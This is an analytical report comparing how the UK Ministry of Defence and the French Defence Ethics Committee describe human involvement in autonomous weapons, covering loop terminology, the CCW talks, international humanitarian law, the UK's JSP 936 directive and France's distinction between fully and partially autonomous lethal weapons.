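# How the UK and French defence ministries describe human involvement in autonomous weapons

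## The loop terms and the two documents

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by the person who activated it. Governments have not agreed on a more exact definition. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) identifies twelve definitions put forward by states and by bodies such as NATO. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over what the phrase means.

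Public debate often describes human involvement by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The UK Ministry of Defence and the ethics committee that advises the French armed forces minister use other terms. The British ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The French committee rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepts partially autonomous ones under conditions.

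### In, on and out of the loop

With a human **in the loop**, a person must approve each attack before the weapon carries it out. The Switchblade 300, an American munition small enough for a soldier's backpack, is a simple example. Its manufacturer says operators must approve every strike and can call one off if, for instance, a civilian enters the area, according to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which the researcher Tom Watts submitted to a UK parliamentary inquiry in April 2023.

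With a human **on the loop**, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is the Phalanx gun on warships in automatic mode, when it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it and can halt it if something goes wrong.

With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and attacks targets once activated, and no person can intervene. Israel's Harpy, a drone designed in the 1980s, searches for enemy radars and destroys itself when it attacks one. If its operators have no link to it after launch, they cannot call off the attack.

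Taddeo and Blanchard credit two documents of November 2012 with reviving a debate that had begun in the early 2000s, but neither document invented this scheme. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, contains all three definitions but presents them as a way people already "often" divided robotic weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, followed two days later. Its glossary has similar categories (semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous), but the word "loop" appears nowhere in it. Later writers matched the two vocabularies, including Human Rights Watch in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

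The loop terms match the American categories only loosely. The American glossary's definition of "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons that a person supervises, so an on-the-loop weapon counts as autonomous. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a separate category.

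"Semi-autonomous", supposedly equivalent to "in the loop", is also a broad category. It allows the operator to select a group of targets instead of a single one, and it includes homing missiles that find their target only after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets they selected. Whether a human is in the loop then depends on how the crew aims and times the shot as well as on the missile's design.

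### What the terms leave out

The three terms distinguish whether a person can act on a single attack before it starts, while it is under way, or not at all once the weapon is active. This is a limited description of human control, because a person can have the chance to act but lack the means to use it well.

An operator is in the loop whether they approve a strike after studying live video of the target or because a symbol on a screen has turned red. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom Human Rights Watch quoted in 2012, favoured autonomous weapons but wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

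Watts, drawing on work with his colleague Ingvild Bode, reported that operators of air defence systems already in service had moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it. At times they appeared to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was selecting its targets. Watts also warned that public sources generally do not allow outsiders to verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell which loop term applies to a weapon in use.

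A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. The Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once, and an incoming missile leaves a sailor seconds to judge whether the gun has chosen correctly. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would satisfy the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive contains no answer. The campaigners proposed treating a weapon as fully autonomous whenever human supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. This is sensible, but the category then depends on the quality of supervision, which the loop terms provide no way to measure.

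The loop terms' largest omission is what people decide before launch. Suppose a navy fires two munitions that it cannot recall. One can attack only warships, inside a small box of open sea, for fifteen minutes. The other can attack anything it classifies as a military vehicle, along a populated coast, until its fuel runs out. The human is out of the loop in both cases, although the officer who launched the first munition decided nearly everything about what it could hit.

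Some governments have written such limits into their definitions or rules. In 2017, Norway excluded from "fully autonomous weapons" highly automatic systems that operate within tight limits of space and time. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required weapons to complete their attacks in a time frame consistent with the commander's intentions. The current version, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, adds a geographic area and other operational constraints.

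A weapon can also move between categories during a mission. If the data link to a supervised weapon fails and the weapon keeps attacking, the human is out of the loop until the link returns. In 2012, the US Department of Defense addressed a version of this problem by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not pick new targets after losing contact.

The shorthand has misled people inside the armed forces as well. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was "simply wrong". US policy does not prohibit weapons that operate with a human out of the loop, but it requires a design that lets commanders and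 operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. They can exercise that judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving every shot.

### Critical functions, the Geneva talks and the law

**Critical functions** are those that bear directly on the use of force, such as identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon can do many other things by itself, such as holding its altitude, without troubling anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, based its 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon on critical functions. It covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe draws on the same definition.

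Describing each function separately is more exact than giving the whole weapon a single label. For example, a drone may navigate and track by itself while a person decides whether it fires. But the terms for these functions are still disputed. The ICRC uses "select" to cover searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The Pentagon's glossary defines target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. Under that definition, a weapon can find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, and still be semi-autonomous as long as a human makes that determination.

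States debate these matters mainly in Geneva, under the UN **Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)**, a treaty that restricts or bans particular types of weapon. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. In 2017 a formal **Group of Governmental Experts (GGE)** took over the talks, where governments examine the technology and its military, ethical and legal aspects. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can hold up a result.

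The group has nonetheless affirmed eleven guiding principles. Under them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also allow human-machine interaction to take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so people may exercise control long before an attack. States have since negotiated over a fuller text.

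The first of the eleven principles is that **international humanitarian law (IHL)**, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to all weapon systems. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
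- **Precaution:** those who plan or order an attack must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

The dispute is over whether people can comply with the rules through a machine; hardly anyone disputes the rules themselves. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that no robot could understand human intentions well enough to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. Taddeo and Blanchard treat this as a limit of present systems that better ones might in theory overcome. They regard the objection from human dignity as deeper because it holds however good the machine becomes. The difficulty also depends on the setting, since a system that fires only at missiles over open water rarely has to tell a civilian from a fighter.

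Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this **Article 36 review** itself. The British campaign group Article 36 is named after the provision but has no part in the review.

### Ministry policy and a committee's advice

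The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is ministry policy. The government announced it to Parliament in a written statement on 15 June 2022 (Hansard, 2022) and published it alongside the ministry's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). Most of the policy concerns AI in general, "from back office to battlefield". Weapons take up about a page of the main text and a one-page annex.

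The UK ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, answers for AI policy across defence, and each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must have an officer accountable for AI ethics. A later internal directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936*, turns the policy into working rules. These arrangements bind the department, but ministers can change them without passing a law. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) was still based on the 2022 ethical principles.

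One annex of the British document lists expert advisers, including Mariarosaria Taddeo, co-author of the comparison of definitions, and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The panel advised on the ministry's general ethical principles for AI but had no role in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons, so its members' inclusion does not imply that they endorse the weapons requirement.

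The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), by contrast, is advice. The armed forces minister requested it on 10 January 2020, the day the committee came into existence, and the committee delivered it on 29 April 2021. The committee issues opinions and recommendations to inform political and military authorities. One of its members explained in War on the Rocks that it reports directly to the minister, but it cannot give orders.

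The minister nominated all eighteen members of the committee. They include two retired generals who had headed the defence staff and the army, serving officers, ministry officials, a robotics specialist from the national aerospace research centre, professors of history, geopolitics and neurology, and the president of a banking group. Because so many members were insiders, the opinion is good evidence of how senior French defence circles think, but it is not an order to the armed forces.

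The French committee wrote six "principles" and twenty-five "guidelines" full of "must" and "should", but these words express what it recommends that the ministry require, whereas "must" in the British policy expresses what the ministry requires of itself. France's refusal to use fully autonomous lethal weapons is a government position, which the government had declared before the opinion appeared and the committee endorsed. The committee's own definitions and conditions would have the same force only if the ministry adopted them.

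An appendix to the opinion lists questions for the legal review of a new weapon, and several cover matters that the loop terms omit. Reviewers should ask how much mental load the system puts on its operators, up to what point the chain of command should be able to cancel its action, and how it should behave when communications fail.

The main documents appeared in this order:

- **19 November 2012:** Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
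- **21 November 2012:** the US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09.
- **29 April 2021:** the French Defence Ethics Committee delivers its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons.
- **15 June 2022:** the UK Ministry of Defence publishes *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and the Defence AI Strategy.
- **25 January 2023:** the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaces the 2012 directive.
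- **2024:** ministers point to the 2022 documents as their overall approach in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, and the defence ministry issues JSP 936.
- **January 2025:** the French committee gives the minister a broader opinion on military AI, the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025).

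## The UK requirement of context-appropriate human involvement

### The earlier definition

Before 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomy so strictly that no existing weapon met the definition. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, compares this with the American definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets once activated. Some weapons already in service meet the American definition. Enemark thought the British one seemed to apply only to weapons run entirely by AI far more advanced than any that then existed.

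The definition determined what the ministry was promising when it said that it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any. The campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that as long as the definition described a machine nobody could build, the ministry could give its weapons more and more autonomy without breaking this pledge. A Lords committee on AI had asked the government to bring the definition into line with other countries' usage, but ministers refused.

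The ministry loosened its position a little in a 2018 concept note, whose annex distinguished several uses of the word "autonomous". Engineers may apply it to even a simple mechanical device, but in ethics and law it implies an agency that no machine has. The ministry placed its official definition in this ethical and legal sense, then suggested that autonomy was "more useful" as a relative term for how much of a task a machine performs and how much a person controls directly. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this and advised the ministry not to rush into a new definition, but to describe the human control it wanted to keep when forces choose targets at particular places and times. Four years later the ministry did roughly that, though in much less detail than the group had in mind.

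### The 2022 text

The policy of June 2022 states the requirement twice, in slightly different words. In the main text, the UK Ministry of Defence insists on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry says this could be either live supervision by a human or control through setting the system's "operational parameters". A person may therefore watch the weapon and intervene, or decide beforehand what it can do and then leave it alone. The policy does not list the parameters that someone must set.

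Annex C, on lethal autonomous weapons, sounds stricter. In it, the UK opposes weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The annex does not define "meaningful", which comes from the international debate. Enemark explains that the word is used there to distinguish genuine control from the illusion of it.

"Throughout their lifecycle" is harder to interpret. An attack is part of a weapon's life, so on a strict reading somebody would have to be involved during the attack. The main text accepts settings fixed in advance, which rules out that reading. The two passages are consistent only if people exercise judgement at each stage (design, testing, approval, planning) and that judgement determines the settings used in the attack. The ministry later confirmed something close to this in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of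 Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), which said that qualified people influence, direct or limit a system's behaviour at "numerous points".

The closest thing to a test is in another annex, among the general ethical principles for AI. The officer answerable for a system should accept that responsibility only if satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". More dangerous systems therefore need more control, but the officer still has to judge how much is enough.

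### The argument for leaving the form open

The ministry does not present its reasoning as a formal argument, but the 2022 policy and the papers that followed contain one. Step by step, it runs:

1. Responsibility for an attack stays with people, whatever the machine does.
2. People can exercise control at several stages of a weapon's life, including long before an attack.
3. The right form of control depends on the weapon and its use.
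4. Live supervision can sometimes defeat the weapon's purpose.
5. The ministry should therefore settle the form of involvement case by case, through systematic review.

The Lords committee agreed that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons, which hardly anyone disputes. But a state can hold a commander responsible for a weapon that the commander had no means of controlling. Enemark argues that blame has to be fair. If a force names someone in advance who could neither understand nor interrupt what the AI did, he sees that person as a scapegoat and the real fault as unaddressed. The UK accepts part of this. Its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* states that personnel must understand, through training, how to use the system and what effect to expect. It also denies that attention to the whole lifecycle shifts a commander's accountability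 onto developers.

The Ministry of Defence gave the Lords examples of control before use (testing, risk management, operator training), during use (targeting procedures, parameters, monitoring) and after use (reports, investigations, system updates). Controls before use work only to the extent that somebody foresaw the situation, and those after use can improve only later attacks.

Enemark's example is the Harpy, a drone whose users limit it to attacking radars within a set area and time. But if people approach the radar after launch, the drone apparently cannot call off its attack, and its operators may not be able to either. Preset limits can replace supervision only where little that matters is likely to change between launch and impact, which may be true of a small area of open sea for a few minutes but is rarely true of a town. This is the weakest step in the ministry's argument, because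 the policy treats such limits as an alternative to supervision without saying when they are adequate.

The UK's list of relevant factors includes the purpose of use, the physical or digital environment, the likely threats, timing and the risk that the system behaves in unintended ways. The ministry told the Lords that an engagement at sea, or a high-speed air defence system, might justify more autonomy than a complex urban setting would. Enemark agrees that acceptable control can vary in this way. The ministry could still set a minimum while letting the amount of supervision vary. For example, it could require every weapon operating without supervision to have a time limit and a boundary.

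The ministry claims only that live supervision is not *always* necessary, and the policy's example of a ship under attack from missiles too fast for a human to counter proves this. The example has little bearing on a slow weapon circling over land, whose operator would have time to look. The 2022 policy itself says that AI can deliver speed and accuracy "to a very high degree" without taking over problematic amounts of discretion. Enemark suggests that designers might sometimes slow the AI down so that its operators can keep up. That would be useless against an incoming missile but reasonable when operators have minutes to act.

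**Case-by-case review.** After describing the legal reviews of new weapons, the policy says the ministry will decide on human involvement "similarly systematically". The ministry promises a comparable process but does not say that the legal reviewers will make the decision. The distinction matters because a weapon could pass legal review without having the human involvement the policy requires.

The ministry has since described the legal reviews as iterative, with a new review if an update materially changes the weapon. The Lords had asked for fixed thresholds for weapons that keep learning after deployment. In its reply, the ministry gave nothing more specific than "material changes" and conceded that its review process would have to adapt to such systems.

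### What the pledge rules out

In its 2024 submission, the United Kingdom repeated that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them. It defined these as weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability.

The UK's pledge not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those without context-appropriate human involvement, is close to circular because the ministry itself decides what involvement is appropriate. If the ministry follows its own policy, it can never approve a weapon that is "fully autonomous" in the UK sense, since it must find the human involvement sufficient before approving any weapon.

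The second half of the definition adds little, because the same submission says that human responsibility cannot be removed, whatever the level of autonomy. If that is right, no weapon could operate outside human responsibility, and what the pledge rules out depends entirely on the phrase about involvement.

The submission tries to tie that phrase to a standard. It says involvement must produce "meaningful human control" sufficient to satisfy the UK's policies, its ethical principles and IHL. The policies refer back to the requirement itself, and the ethical principles require control in proportion to risk, which is again a matter of judgement. IHL is an independent standard, but it binds the UK with or without the pledge.

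The pledge would exclude a weapon that troops released with no limits and no understanding of what it might hit. It is better than the old pledge because it applies to weapons that can exist, and people can argue about whether a given weapon breaks it. But it sets no standard that an outsider could use to show that the ministry had broken it.

Ministers have not drawn attention to the change. A written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, calls the position on fully autonomous weapons, as the UK defines them, "clear and unchanged". The next sentence begins "When deploying autonomous weapon systems" and promises meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. The pledge therefore leaves the UK free to deploy what most other people call autonomous weapons.

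### Objections and replies

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign responded to the policy in June 2022 with a statement on Article 36's website, *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the ministry's decision to drop the "sci-fi-esque" definition and to give ethical as well as legal reasons for setting limits. But they objected that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything", leaving the public to trust the military to decide.

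They identified three omissions in the policy. It did not require control over how long a weapon operates and over what area. It did not require users to understand the target profile, meaning the pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack, and what might trigger it by mistake. It also did not say whether a machine may identify and fire on human beings. "Operational parameters" could well include time and area, so the first omission is partly a matter of detail. The last is a real gap, because a weapon that attacks people raises questions that a weapon aimed at missiles does not.

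In September 2022, three months after publication, the requirement was in force but the ministry was still working out what it meant. Asked in Parliament how the ministry would elaborate the concept to guide officers on which weapons and uses were acceptable, Baroness Goldie said officials were "currently exploring processes" that would include further elaboration (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). On particular weapons, she pointed to the Article 36 reviews, which serving military lawyers carry out and which inform the instructions for using each system.

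The House of Lords set up its Committee on AI in Weapon Systems in January 2023. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. In its report, published that December, the committee found that the ministry's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) describes the committee's members as coming entirely from the core of the political and security establishment.

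The committee called context-appropriate control "a difficult concept to define", and thought that a minimum level would have to reflect the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long the system is used. It wanted human control at every stage, above all in selecting and attacking targets. Under its proposed definition, a "fully" autonomous weapon could identify and select targets and use lethal force against them, with no more input from an operator after activation. A "partially" autonomous weapon would be one with varying degrees of autonomy in its critical functions.

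The Ministry of Defence refused in February 2024 to adopt any official definition. It gave two main reasons:

- **Politics.** Campaigners and some states treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. With Russia at war in Ukraine, the ministry considered this a threat to British defence interests.
- **Substance.** The committee's definitions describe what a weapon could do in one part of its life and ignore the controls around it. A ban built on them could catch a system that its users had prevented from behaving autonomously at all.

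The substantive argument has some merit, since a weapon's capabilities are a poor guide to how a military will use it. But it is an argument against banning everything the definition covers, which the committee had not proposed. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 without banning the weapons it describes. The political reason seems to have mattered more, and the ministry acknowledged the argument that definitions help policymaking.

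In its response, the government accepted that people using autonomous weapons need proper training and that accountability cannot pass to machines. The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, on a motion from the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

### From policy to working rules

The elaboration promised in 2022 arrived in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936. It covers all defence AI, from personnel software to weapons, and it turns the requirement into tasks that a project team must carry out:

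- **Record the involvement.** For every agreed context of use, the team must state where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is ultimately responsible. If the context changes, it must look again at how they exercise control.
- **Bound the system.** The team must define the operating context and put measures in place to constrain behaviour. The constraints may be "geospatial, temporal, or functional".
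- **Divide the work.** It must analyse which functions fall to people and which to the AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy, and show that no gap in accountability results.
- **Rate the risk.** Critical and severe ethical risks go to the second permanent secretary, or exceptionally to ministers. Moderate and minor ones can stay within the organisation running the project.

The directive improves considerably on the 2022 text. A team that follows it will produce a written account of human involvement that others can check. The reference to limits of space and time partly addresses the campaigners' concerns, although the directive lists these only as forms that constraints *may* take.

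The risk rating has a weakness because teams score the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. A very dangerous weapon can therefore receive a modest rating, and a lower level of approval, if its developers are confident in its controls. However, the directive singles out AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention and requires teams to halt development or deployment if the ethical risks become unacceptable.

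JSP 936 does not rule out any category of weapon in advance. It contains no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, and the ministry argues that such a list is impossible. Compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. The ministry accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver ethically but thinks it "much more likely" that developers could make any given concept comply.

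The directive also describes an autonomous system, for its own purposes, as one that acts on "high-level goal-setting" from humans and can choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". The second phrase comes from the old definition, but that definition required a system to understand a commander's intent, which is much harder than acting on goals. The description covers autonomous systems in general and is not an official definition of an autonomous weapon. The ministry found it useful for its engineers nine months after declining to define autonomous weapons.

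The covering note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. Much of the practical method is in Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page from an ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, said in 2025 that Part 2 was not available to the general public, so outsiders can read that teams must assess a weapon but not how the ministry scores it.

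Dstl has also worked on the underlying idea. Boardman and McNeish discuss it in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for NATO's science and technology organisation, and note that some military AI systems are reportedly already in operational use. The UK had described the lifecycle approach before the 2022 policy, in working papers for the GGE in 2018 and 2020.

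### Norms of use before a treaty

At the CCW the UK has argued for agreed standards on how to use autonomous weapons and against a new treaty restricting them. Its 2022 policy favoured "norms of use and positive obligations", together with agreement on what would make a system inherently unable to comply with IHL.

In March 2023 the UK co-sponsored draft articles that would prevent weapons that, by their nature, nobody could use lawfully. In May it joined 51 other states in a statement on appropriate human involvement throughout a weapon's life. It also proposed that the GGE write an authoritative account of how IHL applies, with agreed best practice. Later that year it joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

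The United Kingdom gave its reasons in the 2024 submission. It sees no gap in IHL, which already governs every weapon, whatever the technology. It also thinks any new rules would have to apply to all the countries likely to develop such systems, so those countries must negotiate them. It therefore calls the CCW's consensus rule "crucial".

The campaigners had already objected in 2022 that consensus had deadlocked the forum, and that most states in it wanted new law. A treaty without the main military powers would not restrict their weapons, but under a consensus rule any one of them can block a treaty. The UK's preferred prohibition would also change little, since it covers weapons that IHL already makes unlawful to use.

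The submission ends with tasks for the GGE, including analysing context-appropriate human involvement and working out how to apply it in different settings. Parliament had been asking the ministry to do much the same work since 2022.

### The policy in 2026

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. The funding covers up to 24 armed autonomous drones, due to operate alongside Apache helicopters by 2030, and includes £100 million for a taskforce whose projects include AI-enabled swarms. Decisions about appropriate human involvement will therefore soon apply to many real weapons.

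The plan's section on AI promises a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, with implementation plans from each area of defence, and "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use. It sets no rule about who must approve a strike. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence still described JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The directive calls for a review at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026.

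The ministry's outside advice on ethics is changing too. The Lords wanted the ministry to widen the remit of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members are listed in the 2022 policy, to cover autonomous weapons. The ministry replied in 2024 that the panel's terms of reference already included them. By then the panel had met six times, and in September 2023 it had considered how three research projects were applying the ethical principles. The ministry promised to publish the panel's minutes. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record an update on JSP 936 and on the senior officers who would be accountable for AI ethics in each defence organisation. The 2026 investment plan mentions drawing on outside expertise through a "new AI Expert Advisory Group", but that passage does not specify whether the group will examine weapons or how it relates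 to the ethics panel.

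## The French committee's line between fully and partially autonomous weapons

The British ministry refuses to define an autonomous weapon, but the French Defence Ethics Committee defined two kinds in 2021. The committee rejects fully autonomous weapons, which can rewrite their own rules, and accepts, under conditions, partially autonomous weapons, which make decisions within limits that a commander has set.

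### Distrust of the word "autonomous"

The French Defence Ethics Committee thinks the word "autonomy" is misleading when applied to machines. In philosophy, autonomy is a human being's ability to set their own rules, and the committee holds that no machine has it. A weapon's autonomy comes from automation run by software, and people wrote all of the software's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules".

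This view was already common in French defence circles. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, the members of parliament de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020) quoted the senior armaments engineer Patrick Bezombes, who blamed scientists, industry and the media for borrowing words like "learning" and "intelligence" from living things. He compared the public to a child who has nightmares after hearing Frankenstein stories.

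The committee kept the word "autonomy" but used it in the robotics sense of "decision-making autonomy". A robot is autonomous in this sense if it can work independently of any other agent in a changing environment, computing what to do and then doing it, while complying with specifications that people wrote. The committee objects to weapons that can depart from those specifications, not to this kind of autonomy itself.

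### The two definitions

The committee defines LAWS as lethal weapons programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation, especially the rules on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. They can also compute decisions and act on them without human command assessing the situation. In the French original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the weapon uses "cette programmation" (this programming) to compute its decision, so the two parts of the definition describe one process in which the weapon rewrites its rules and then acts on the new ones. The English version does not make this link.

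Partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (**PALWS**) are weapons to which command can assign tasks in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement. Command assigns these tasks after assessing the situation, on its own responsibility, and within limits of space, time and conditions. The weapon must also have safeguards or built-in features that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and to report. A PALWS may therefore find a target and fire at it without anyone approving that particular shot.

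The committee treats merely automated weapons as a separate category. Its examples are a naval mine that detects a warship and a proximity fuse on an air-to-air missile, each with one main sensor and one main reaction. The mine fits this category poorly, because the committee also describes automated weapons as performing "non-critical" functions such as camouflage, and blowing up a ship is a critical function. The committee exempts the mine because its mechanism is simple, even though a simple mechanism can also kill the wrong people.

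The committee's definitions also leave some weapons without a name. If troops released a weapon with fixed rules but no safeguards and no limits on where it goes, it would not be one of the committee's LAWS, because it could not change its rules, and it would fail the conditions for a PALWS. The committee's guidelines would still forbid anyone to use it.

The French term for a PALWS is SALIA, *système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, or lethal weapon system "integrating autonomy". The Comité d'éthique de la défense calls the distinction between a PALWS and a LAWS "une différence de nature", a difference in kind. The committee itself proposed the English acronym in a footnote, but "partially" suggests a difference of degree, as though a PALWS with enough added autonomy would become a LAWS. The French wording fits the definitions better, since a PALWS may have a great deal of autonomy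 as long as it stays inside its framework.

### Why the committee rejects LAWS

The French government had already renounced LAWS, and the committee gave four reasons for agreeing:

- **Chain of command.** LAWS would break it. French military rules make commanders fully responsible for the orders they give, but no commander would have ordered what a weapon did under rules it had written for itself.
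- **The constitution.** The committee cites the principle of *libre disposition de la force armée*, which the official translation renders as "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces". "Dispose of" here means to decide how to use them. That power belongs to the president and the government, and a weapon that changed its own mission would take part of it away.
- **IHL.** LAWS would offer no assurance of compliance. The committee's example is a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not resolve such cases the same way every time, so programmers can hardly write the answer in advance.
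- **Military ethics.** LAWS would offend against honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. Giving a machine the task of opening fire could also cause an identity crisis in the forces.

The arguments from the chain of command and the constitution support the committee's line between fully and partially autonomous weapons, because they concern weapons that act outside their orders. The other two arguments also apply to PALWS. A PALWS with permission to engage could meet the same armed youth and would also open fire. On IHL, the committee can fairly answer that a commander who has assessed the situation can keep a PALWS away from places where such encounters are likely.

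The committee's position on ethics is less settled. It states that using PALWS is not in itself contrary to military honour, but later says it is "fair to wonder" whether targeting and opening fire should be tasks for a PALWS at all. It leaves that question, which many critics consider the main one, to a risk analysis that excludes no technology in advance.

The committee would also rule out manufacturing and exporting LAWS, but it wants research on autonomy to continue, partly so that French forces can defend themselves against LAWS used by others. Its chair, Bernard Pêcheur, expected states to field autonomous systems fairly soon and terrorist groups to try to do the same, according to a press summary by SDQuébec (2021).

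### The conditions for PALWS

The committee accepts partially autonomous weapons (PALWS) because it expects military benefits from them. They could react faster than a human crew to a swarm of small drones or to missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound. They could also guard a base without tiring and clear bombs so that soldiers don't have to. But the committee warns that leaders might use them too readily because no French soldier's life is at risk.

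It therefore wants five guarantees, the "5 Cs", before anyone designs or fields a PALWS. These are command (a clear chain of responsibility), risk control (analysis, validation and feedback from operations), compliance (legal checks throughout the weapon's life), competence (training) and confidence (formal qualification of the critical functions and control over the hardware and software). Most of this would suit any complicated weapon. The guidelines on use are more specific to autonomy:

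- **Targets and cancellation (G5).** Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. The French word is *objectifs*, which can also mean objectives, so the guideline does not clearly stop a PALWS from choosing among targets that fit its orders.
- **Employment framework (G6).** For every mission, command sets the target, limits of space and time, constraints and engagement rules. A PALWS should never operate without this framework or be able to depart from it unless command intervenes.
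- **New frameworks (G7).** Command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework. The English text applies this "in any urgent operational situation". The French is stricter: "quelle que soit l'urgence", however urgent the situation.
- **Other weapons (G8).** One PALWS may not give another a mission outside the initial framework without command's prior approval.
- **Learning (G9).** Someone should specify the conditions under which a PALWS may learn during a mission and use the results to compute new tasks.
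- **Deactivation (G17).** There should be mechanisms to keep human control, including emergency deactivation "if necessary".

The committee's list of possible mechanisms includes self-destruction when the weapon loses contact, constant communication, tracking and a device for aborting a manoeuvre. The committee treats an off switch as one safeguard among several. SDQuébec's summary described PALWS as letting humans take back control as a last resort, which presents an option as a requirement.

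### How firm the line is

In a footnote, the French Defence Ethics Committee reports that some experts consider a machine able to "modify its own programming" an oxymoron, because a human must have programmed that ability. If they are right, LAWS as the committee defines them cannot exist, and renouncing them has no practical effect. But engineers can give a machine this ability without choosing the changes it makes. They write the procedure by which a learning system learns, and they may be unable to predict the rules it arrives at.

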